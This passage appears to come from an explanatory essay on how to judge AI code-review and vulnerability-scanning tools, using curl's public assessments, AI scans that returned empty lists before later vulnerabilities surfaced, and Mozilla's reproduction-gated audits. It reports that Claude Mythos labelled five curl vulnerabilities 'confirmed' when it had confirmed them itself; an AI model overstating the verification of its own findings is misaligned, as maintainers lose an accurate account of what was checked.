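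The same ambiguity affects any figure for an AI code reviewer's precision or the share of its comments that developers accept. A developer can accept a comment because it prevents a leak or because it fixes a spelling mistake. A Copilot comment that no developer marks as incorrect may be right, or nobody may have read it. Curl's figures are more informative than most because the maintainers assessed all 45 claims and left the discussions public.

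An AI reviewer's own labels are no substitute for a concrete mechanism. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced a report on curl that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Tsai quotes Stenberg, who found the word a little amusing because the AI had done the confirming itself. According to SecurityWeek, Mythos found a single curl bug.

### An empty list in August

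All these figures cover only reported flaws. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own system, and by the next day Stenberg counted 29 reports from it. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that six vulnerabilities from AISLE's work entered the public catalogue. Fort's article is company publicity, and it doesn't establish that AISLE's system is better overall, since a different scanner may look in different places.

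The following weeks support the narrower point that an empty list meant little. Stenberg (2026) announced on his blog that curl's October 14 release addressed 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, a rating the project had used only twice since 2021. Developers may have introduced some of these after August, but probably not most of them. A detection rate for Mythos or Codex computed in August from the vulnerabilities then known would have been far too high.

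The AI Cyber Challenge avoids this problem for the planted flaws, because the organizers knew where they were. Its results can't show how many other flaws the finalists missed.

### Better models and stricter rules arrived together

In Mozilla's earlier AI audits, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and listed what looked wrong, but their false alarms made the method impractical. The newer system runs test cases and, by Mozilla's account, dismisses suspected flaws that it can't reproduce. Because the models also changed, comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of the requirement. Mozilla credits both the testing and the newer models, and says each new model improved every stage, from spotting a flaw to writing the test case.

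The quality of reports to curl recovered without a comparable rule. The project had stopped paying for reports and had switched submission platforms twice in about two months, while reporters' models kept improving. Any of these changes could have helped, so a strict rule isn't the only possible explanation for Mozilla's success.

The controlled tests of reproduced faults described earlier give better grounds than the Firefox record for trusting the gate itself, because the software in those tests accepted no attempt on a repaired program. Mozilla does not report how many suspicions its system discarded because no test case worked, and some of those may have been real flaws that crash only on the second run. To find out, Mozilla could have one current model search the same files twice, once with permission to run code and once without, and have engineers examine a sample of the suspicions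 dropped in each search.
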